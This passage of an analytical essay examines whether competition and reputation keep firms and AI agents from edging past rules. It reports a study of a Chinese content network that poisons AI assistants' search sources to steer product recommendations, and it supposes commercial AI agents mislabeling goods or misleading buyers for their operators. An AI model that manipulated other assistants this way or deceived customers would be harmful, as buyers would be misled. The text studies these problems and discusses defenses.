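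Language models may change which pages rank highly. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* cites recent findings that rankers built on language models rank text written by language models higher. Human authors could then lose places to machine-written pages that are no better, which would give them a reason to use a model too. Google's policy prohibits mass-producing pages by any method, so a single useful page written by a machine doesn't violate it.

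Authors in these contests compete with one another, but no one enforces rules. The contests show how quickly successful conduct spreads when everyone can see the winners, but not whether authors would hold back to avoid a penalty.

### Articles written for AI assistants

An AI assistant with web search reads a few pages and gives its user one answer. Companies now sell influence over those pages, a service called generative engine optimization (GEO). In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one such operation in China. They invented a company and ordered two promotional articles about it from a GEO vendor. Starting from the accounts that published the articles, they searched for the names of other clients and found 3,755 accounts on three content platforms that appeared to belong to the network. The 1,985 accounts they analyzed had published about 466,000 promotional articles,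 mostly for ordinary products such as skin cream and liver supplements.

These accounts had few followers; the median on Bilibili, the study's main platform, was nine. The articles were meant for search engines and AI assistants to find.

Tang and colleagues then put shopping questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Network accounts had written at least 4.5 percent of the pages the assistants cited. Counting every page that names the client in question raises the share to 20 percent, but some of those pages are probably genuine coverage. Baidu's assistant cited the network most, largely through Baidu's own publishing platform. Asked to rank road bikes, it twice repeated a "one king and four queens" hierarchy of brands that the network had been promoting, with a client as the king.

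In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52 percent of answers and the leading brand in each category in 68 percent. The data don't clearly support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the articles work. Clients that published more articles weren't named more often, and some clients were well known for other reasons. Assistants named the client in 59 percent of answers when a cited page mentioned it and in 15 percent otherwise, but a popular brand would appear in both the pages and the answers without any paid articles. Randomly choosing which products to promote in an experiment would settle this. The closest thing to such an experiment is a Chinese television broadcast in March 2026, which showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days.

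Chinese law requires advertising to be recognizable as such, and much of this promotion probably breaks that law. The network avoids punishment because each article looks like ordinary writing.

### What changed after the broadcast

The broadcast had used ranked lists of products as its example, and these fell from half of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026. Articles built around a buyer's question became more common, and the number of active accounts didn't fall. One client's campaign kept using ranked lists until early September, then switched to other formats within days, at about the time China's internet regulator named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Some of the new articles were framed as corrections of misleading rankings. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the network was avoiding enforcement or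 its clients had asked for something different.

These records show two kinds of adaptation. In September, accounts that were already promoting the client published the articles in new formats. But when ranked lists first took over, between 2024 and 2025, established accounts hardly changed. Their median share of ranked lists rose from 7 to 10 percent, while accounts that joined in 2025 used the format for 79 percent of their promotional articles. This resembles Alchian's travelers, since the population changed mainly because new members replaced or outnumbered the old ones. The selection was presumably intentional, though, because people at the vendor would have chosen what the new accounts published.

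### Defenses for assistants

Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam, so its policies for ordinary results apply to them too. Judging articles one at a time is unlikely to be enough against a network like the one in China. Tang and colleagues recommend looking for coordination, such as many accounts promoting the same obscure brand on the same days. A platform that recognized the pattern could remove hundreds of accounts together, another case of correlated removal.

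Such a purge would also remove innocent accounts. A reviewer checked a sample of the accounts the method identified and found that about 92 percent belonged to the network. If that rate held for all 2,397 accounts identified on Bilibili, removing them would shut down about 185 by mistake.

Assistants could also search in several ways and combine the results, because many known attacks work only for a particular query. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* suggests this but predicts that attackers will respond by targeting the part of the system that writes the queries.

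### Accounts are short-lived, operators may not be

More than half of the Bilibili accounts that joined the network in 2025 had published no promotional articles in the last sixty days of the study. Clients stayed longer than accounts did. Among clients with at least fifty articles, a client's longest campaign typically lasted about six months, and more than half of the smaller clients came back for at least three campaigns. Many accounts also used the same templates, so a successful headline could stay in use after the accounts that first published it had stopped posting. Counting only accounts would make the gaming look short-lived, although the business behind it was growing.

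It isn't clear how often a penalty ended an account's activity, because Tang and colleagues could see only accounts that still existed, and those that went quiet may have stopped being useful or lost their clients. Missing the accounts that no longer existed may also have led them to overestimate the network's growth. Some old accounts did return, including 69 that started publishing again after at least a year of silence.

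Penalties deter less when the offender can easily start again. An account with nine followers, for example, has almost no standing to lose by doing so. In the headphone example, a penalty meant a year without earnings, so breaking the rule was profitable unless the monthly chance of a penalty was above 8 percent. If the owner could return under a new name and earn the same again after three months, the chance would have to be above 33 percent. Google's rules against circumvention cover new sites that continue a violation, but Google has to recognize the owner first.

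Evidence about honest sites is weaker still. When Google removed the newspapers' coupon pages in Germany, other sites took their places at the top, so those sites had presumably been losing visitors to rented pages. But some of the newspapers may have been running honest coupon sections. Neither Bevendorff and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues measured how traffic changed at sites that kept to the rules. Honest sites may also lose less in an AI answer than in a ranking, because an assistant can name a network's client without leaving out the leading brand.

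Since August 30, 2026, Google can penalize a coupon page in searches from Chicago but not in searches from Madrid. If the page's competitors lost visitors in Europe but not in the United States, the difference would show how much traffic rented pages take from them. The comparison would be clearest in the first months, before Google's systems start ranking the separated sections on their own.

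## Whether loss of reputation keeps firms back from the line

The main objection to the claim that competition pushes firms to the edge of the rules is that established firms have reputations to protect. A company that has traded under one name for decades has far more to lose from a penalty than a disposable promotional account does. If customers and investors desert a firm that breaks the rules, staying well back from the line may be its most profitable choice, even where fines are small.

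### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what could keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises and its managers cared only about money. The seller can save money once by delivering worse goods than it promised, but its customers then stop buying. It earns more by keeping its promises if the future profit it would lose is worth more than the one-time saving.

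Suppose cheating brings in a gain G, and customers' trust is worth a profit of R a year. At a discount rate r, that yearly profit is worth R/r today. If p is the chance that customers find out, the seller does better by staying honest when

p × R/r > G.

If a firm earns a profit of 2 a year and discounts future profit at 10 percent, its future profit is worth 20 today. If exposure would end that profit, any chance of exposure above 50 percent deters the firm from cheating for a gain of 10. If competition cuts the yearly profit to 1, the future profit is worth only 10, and even certain exposure only offsets the gain.

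Klein and Leffler assume that every customer learns of the cheating at once, so p is 1. Yet sellers still cheat in their model if competition pushes the price down to the cost of making good products, because they then have no future profit to lose. Their solution is a higher price. Customers who understand the seller's position pay extra for quality, and they distrust a cheaper seller because it would gain by cheating at the lower price.

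That extra profit attracts new firms, but competition doesn't have to destroy the incentive to be honest. Firms can compete by spending on advertising or on fittings they can't resell. Suppose a restaurant spends 20 on a distinctive sign and interior, and competition leaves it with 2 a year on top of its running costs, an ordinary 10 percent return. The restaurant would still lose the whole 20 if its customers left. If it had spent the money on a van it could sell for 20, it would have lost nothing. Thanassoulis's argument that thin profits leave firms with little to lose therefore applies best to firms that can get their money back when they close.

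The higher price also fails to deter cheating if a cheating firm can expand too quickly. In Klein and Leffler's model, at a discount rate of 5 percent, the firm's output must rise by no more than 20 times what it would sell honestly. A hamburger restaurant could hardly exceed that limit, but a software agent that serves any number of customers at once might exceed it before the first complaints arrived.

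Edge conduct usually brings in a little extra every year instead of one large gain. Suppose a firm earns 2 a year honestly or 3 at the edge, discounts future profit at 10 percent a year, and loses all future profit if customers find out about its edge conduct. If the chance of exposure each year is h, operating at the edge is worth 3/(0.1 + h), compared with 20 for operating honestly, so the firm does better at the edge unless h is above 5 percent. If competition reduces the honest profit to 1 and edge conduct still adds 1, h has to be above 10 percent to deter the firm.

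### Separating lost trust from fines

Researchers usually estimate reputational penalties with event studies, which examine how a company's share price moves when news of misconduct comes out. They measure how closely the shares normally follow the market, calculate how far the price departed from that pattern around the announcement, and subtract the fines and compensation.

Suppose a company is worth £1 billion and its share price normally moves in line with the market. On the day a regulator announces a penalty, the market falls by 1 percent and the company's shares fall by 3 percent. The extra 2 percent fall is a loss of £20 million. If the fine and compensation come to £4 million, the remaining £16 million is the estimated reputational penalty.

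The remainder can also include losses from giving up a profitable practice or from the closer supervision that investors expect. Event studies work only for listed companies, and they measure investors' expectations, which may differ from what customers later do. They also cover only firms that were caught, so a firm that operates successfully at the edge never appears in the data. They can therefore show how much a firm loses by crossing the line, but not how often firms near it cross by mistake.

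### Accounting fraud

The largest estimates of reputational loss come from companies that misled their own investors. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 US federal enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation begun between 1978 and 2002. On average, the firms lost 38 percent of their market value as the news came out. About 9 points of this corrected the inflated price, 3 reflected expected legal penalties, and the remaining 25 were lost reputation.

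Firms lost each dollar by which they had inflated their value, plus another $3.08, when the truth came out. If a firm that escapes detection keeps the whole dollar, an assumption that favors fraud, then fraud pays only when the chance of detection is below about 25 percent.

Nobody knows how likely a firm that falsifies its accounts is to be caught. Karpoff and colleagues note that the number of enforcement actions was about 40 percent of the number of firms that restated their accounts, but they call this a very rough guide. A firm that hid its fraud might never restate its accounts, so the true rate could be much lower. The losses also fell on shareholders, while the managers who falsified the accounts may have had much less to lose.

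### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

News of most American cases comes out over months or years, so it is hard to tell which news caused which fall in the share price. British regulators used to investigate in secret and make one announcement at the end, with the fine and any compensation. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) used these single announcements to get cleaner estimates of the effect on share prices. From 341 announcements between 2001 and 2011, they kept 40 that concerned listed companies and had no leaks or other news that could have moved the share price.

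In 26 of these cases, the firm had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14, the firm had harmed outsiders, as when a bank neglected its checks against money laundering.

| Percent of the firm's market value | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share price over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
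| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0 |
| Estimated reputational effect | −2.31 | +0.43 |

Firms that harmed outsiders paid larger fines but lost no measurable reputation. There are only 14 such cases, so a loss of around 1 percent is still possible, but the difference between these firms and those that harmed customers or investors is unlikely to be due to chance. The result for customers and investors weakens when Armour and colleagues add back most of the cases they had excluded, with an average fall of 1.3 percent in that sample of 80.

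Armour and colleagues report that reputational losses are nearly nine times the fines. In their conclusion they give the same multiple for fines and compensation combined, but by their figures it is only about five.

Studies of pollution are consistent with the result for outsiders. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies that broke environmental laws lost market value about equal to their legal penalties. The sample had 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, but only 148 had documented fines, according to Mirova's document of the same title. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the result and repeated the test on newer cases. Share prices fell by less in those cases, and there was still no significant reputational penalty.

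This pattern makes sense if people mostly protect themselves. A customer who learns that a bank sold unsuitable products has a reason to leave, while a polluting factory's customers get the same goods as before. Volkswagen's diesel fraud harmed both the public and its own customers, who had paid for cars they believed were clean.

Reputation can therefore protect a phone buyer from a dishonest seller but do little for people who live downstream from a factory. In VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo argue that fines should be much higher where the victims are outsiders, because the market doesn't add a penalty of its own. Firms can even benefit from a reputation for misconduct that harms outsiders, as Chilean inspection stations known for easy passes seem to have done.

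Even a large reputational penalty might not make caution the winning strategy. Suppose the factory's customers did care about its waste, and a failed inspection cost it nine times the fine in lost business. Its total loss would equal a tenfold fine, which slowed the edge firms' takeover in the earlier calculation but didn't stop it. The reputational penalty would reduce pollution, but selection wouldn't favor cautious firms unless customers also punished conduct within the permit.

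### Penalties for staying within the law

Tax avoidance is a test of whether the public punishes conduct that the law permits or leaves unsettled. In a survey of nearly 600 corporate tax executives, published in 2014, 69 percent called reputation an important reason for rejecting a tax-planning strategy, and it ranked second among all the reasons they gave.

The reputational damage that firms feared is hard to find. Gallemore, Maydew and Thornock (2014), in *The reputational costs of tax avoidance*, followed 113 firms publicly accused of using tax shelters. Their share prices fell at first but recovered fully within a few weeks. The researchers found little sign of significant costs to the firms or their top executives, and the firms avoided as much tax afterward as before. Retailers may be an exception. An earlier study by Hanlon and Slemrod, *What Does Tax Aggressiveness Signal?*, found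 that share prices reacted more negatively to tax-shelter news for retailers than for firms that don't sell consumer products.

One possible explanation is that the firms with the most to lose never used tax shelters. If so, the accused firms were those that had correctly judged their customers to be indifferent, and their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a famous brand. *An Examination of Reputational Costs and Tax Avoidance* (2017) gives this explanation some support, finding that firms with valuable consumer brands avoided less tax. But those firms may have been wrong to believe that their customers would object.

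Public campaigns can change firms' conduct. In Britain, the charity ActionAid pressured large listed companies that had not met a legal requirement to disclose all their subsidiaries. Dyreng, Hoopes and Wilde (2016) found in *Public Pressure and Corporate Tax Behavior* that those companies then cut back their subsidiaries in tax havens and paid higher tax rates, relative to companies that had already complied. Such a campaign may also attract tax inspectors, so managers could have been reacting to a higher risk of an audit.

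Hanlon, Hoopes and Shackelford (2025), in *Corporate Tax Shaming*, reviewed the literature and reached a similar view. Firms often see a risk to their reputation and change their behavior to avoid scrutiny, but the evidence that customers, employees or investors punish them is weak.

Fear of losing its reputation may be enough to deter a single firm, but fear is a less reliable restraint under competitive selection. If the feared loss rarely comes, a firm that ignores the risk keeps the tax saving, and its rivals can see that it suffered no penalty. Firms leave many tax savings unused, which suggests that they learn this slowly.

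### Competition and recorded violations

Evidence that firms break the law less often under stronger competition challenges the claim more directly. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Do Product Market Threats Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*, studied 8,427 listed American firms outside finance and utilities from 2000 to 2018. They took violations from Violation Tracker, a database of federal enforcement cases with penalties of at least $5,000. The cases ranged from unsafe workplaces to fraud against the government.

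The measure of competition is based on the product descriptions in firms' annual reports. A firm scores higher, meaning it faces a stronger threat, when its rivals add words to their descriptions that already appear in its own. For example, a fitness-watch maker whose description mentions heart-rate sensors would score higher in a year when several other companies began to mention them.

| | Weakest third of competitive threats | Strongest third |
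|---|---|---|
| Firms with at least one violation in a year | 17.0% | 7.4% |

Part of this gap arises because firms under strong threat differ in other ways, such as size. But the link remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for size, profitability, debt, industry and other factors. It also remained when they used lawsuits from federal court records instead of violations.

They then looked at 36 large cuts in import tariffs, which exposed American manufacturers to more foreign competition. They compared affected firms with others over the three years before and after each cut. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but afterward the affected firms' penalties fell by roughly 17 percent relative to the others. They found no such drop when they assigned imaginary tariff cuts to industries at random.

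Their explanation, which is close to Klein and Leffler's, is that customers and employees can leave a firm more easily when it has many rivals, so it loses more from misconduct. Sales grew more slowly at firms with violations, especially in competitive markets. The firms' share prices also fell further in these markets when the news concerned customers or employees. For environmental violations, the fall was statistically insignificant at every level of competition, which fits the British result for outsiders.

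*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, an earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, called competition "an effective deterrent" and reported lower sales after misconduct only among firms under competitive pressure. The later journal version more cautiously describes its main results as associations.

Studies of fraud and suppliers also support the idea that markets discipline firms. *Product Differentiation Benchmarking and Corporate Fraud* found that fraud was 15 to 24 percent less common when a firm's products were one standard deviation more similar to its competitors'. *Do Major Corporate Customers Deter Supplier Misconduct?* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team as the competition study, found that suppliers broke fewer rules after they gained a major corporate customer, and that such customers tended to leave after serious violations. A large buyer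 can afford to investigate its supplier and can do it a lot of damage by leaving, so both p and R are large in Klein and Leffler's condition.

### What fewer violations can mean

Fewer recorded violations could mean that firms broke fewer rules, or that they hid more of their violations. *Product Market Threats and Stock Crash Risk* used a similar measure of competition and found that firms under greater threat were more prone to sudden collapses in their share price. It attributes this to managers under competitive pressure holding back bad news until it all comes out at once. If managers also conceal violations, Violation Tracker will miss some of them.

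Less than half as many firms had violations under the strongest competitive threat as under the weakest, but the average yearly penalty across all firms in each group differed by only $9,741, or about 6 percent of the overall average of $156,544. The violators under the strongest threat must therefore have paid about twice as much each as those under the weakest. This comparison doesn't adjust for size or industry, but it suggests that competition may prevent small violations more than large ones.

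The tariff result may instead reflect plant closures. Workplace safety accounts for about 40 percent of the violations in the data, and a manufacturer that responds to cheap imports by closing an American plant can no longer violate American safety rules there. Chen and colleagues adjust for the value of a firm's assets, but asset value doesn't fully capture where its employees work. The slower sales of violators are also ambiguous, because a firm whose sales are already weakening may break rules to save money.

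The claim also predicts few violations. A factory that stays just inside its discharge limit is rarely fined. If competition punished open violators and favored firms that stopped just short of the legal limit, Violation Tracker would show a decline in misconduct. The study is therefore good evidence against the view that competition drives firms into open lawbreaking, but it can't show whether the law-abiding firms stayed close to the limit or well within it.

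In the same study, firms under more competitive pressure had better safety practices and were more likely to tie executives' pay to environmental and social goals, which suggests they were trying to keep some distance from wrongdoing. But competition wasn't linked to treating employees, customers and others better than avoiding wrongdoing required. That is closer to what one would expect from firms that do only enough to avoid a penalty.

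### Who loses when an AI agent is caught

Klein and Leffler's condition assumes that whoever decides to cheat also loses the future profit. But several parties influence a commercial AI agent's conduct, and each has a different reputation to protect.

| Party | What it controls | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and the terms for using the model | Business from operators and the public |
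| Operator, such as a phone seller | The choice of model and its instructions | Ratings, customers and its marketplace account |
| User of a shopping agent | The task and access to accounts | Accounts with the shops it visits |

If an AI agent mislabels a phone battery, buyers will usually blame the seller named on the listing. The seller can give the agent stricter instructions or replace it, so the seller's reputation acts as a check much as it would with a human employee. The agent's developer could also restrain it through training, but may never hear about the complaint.

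A developer has more to lose than an operator if people connect an agent's misconduct with its model. Suppose a million copies of a model each have a one-in-a-million chance per month of causing a scandal, and a month with a scandal costs the developer $50 million in future profit. A scandal would occur in about 63 percent of months, and the average cost would be about $32 a month for each copy. An operator with a single copy and a business worth $100,000 faces an expected loss of 10 cents a month, even if a scandal would ruin it. The developer might therefore forbid conduct that most operators would accept.

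Operators bear only part of the damage they do to the developer's reputation. Klein and Leffler describe the same problem among firms whose products customers can't tell apart. If buyers blame the whole industry for bad goods, a firm that sells them bears only a small part of the lost sales it causes, so quality falls. Similarly, when an operator instructs its agent to mislead buyers, much of the damage falls on the developer and on honest operators that use the same model.

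Whether the developer suffers depends on whom its agent harms. The phone buyer is the operator's customer but an outsider to the developer. In the British cases, firms that harmed outsiders suffered no measurable loss of reputation. A developer might lose many customers if its agents cheated the businesses that deployed them, but few if the agents cheated other people for those businesses. Some operators might prefer a model with a record of cheating others on its operator's behalf. Large corporate clients could be an important exception if they avoid unreliable models as they avoid suppliers with serious violations.

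Loss of reputation can also hurt operators who did nothing wrong. If customers abandon a model after one operator misuses it, careful operators lose business too. The effect on honest users is much like the removal of many copies of the model at once, even if no regulator or marketplace has acted.

### Names that agents can keep or discard

The sellers in Klein and Leffler's model have known identities, and one that loses its customers can't start again in the same industry under a new name. Many online agents meet neither condition, because an operator can open another account in minutes and platforms can't always recognize an agent.

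A good record is still worth something if it takes time to build. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, had an established seller offer vintage postcards under its own name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8 percent more under the established name. If the phone seller has monthly sales of $300,000, an 8 percent premium is worth $24,000 a month. If a new account needs six months to earn that premium, starting again costs $144,000. The edge seller's advantage of $15,000 a month would then disappear if the seller's chance of losing the account were above about 10 percent a month.

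A marketplace could discourage sellers with a bad reputation from starting again under a new account by requiring a deposit or by linking each account to a registered company, though small sellers might struggle to afford a large deposit.

An AI agent's reputation may also no longer reflect how it behaves. An operator can earn a good rating with one model and keep it after switching to a cheaper one. Even an update from the same developer can change an agent's behavior, as happened between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in the vending tests. Conversely, a thousand new accounts may have no record even though they all run a model whose behavior is well known elsewhere. Buyers would learn more from a rating that identified both the operator and the model version than from one that identified only one of them.

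### Whether agents make use of a record

Reputation restrains AI agents only if the agents they trade with respond to it. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which one agent could give up resources and another received double what the first gave up. Agents could see how their partners had recently treated others. The richer half of each group survived to the next generation, and new agents learned from the survivors' strategies.

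Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous over the generations and ended with more resources. Groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did less well, and GPT-4o agents did worst. In another version, agents could also spend resources to punish an ungenerous partner, but only the Claude groups benefited. The same information about past conduct therefore supported cooperation in one population but did little in another. These models are now old, and the game had no customers or written rules, so the ranking is weak evidence about current commercial agents.

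Sellers can also fake a good reputation, for example with false reviews. Microsoft researchers tested this in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where AI agents chose businesses for their users. Some businesses invented evidence of popularity or claimed false credentials. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these tactics, but some smaller models sent more money to the businesses that used them. Where buyers' agents are this easy to mislead, faking a good reputation takes less effort than earning one.

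Accurate ratings still depend on what buyers notice. Few people could tell that a phone battery holds 87 percent of its original capacity instead of 90, so the second phone seller might keep excellent ratings. A buyer's agent could check the capacity when the phone arrived and report it to the marketplace. If most agents did this, the seller would lose customers for small breaches that the marketplace does not punish.
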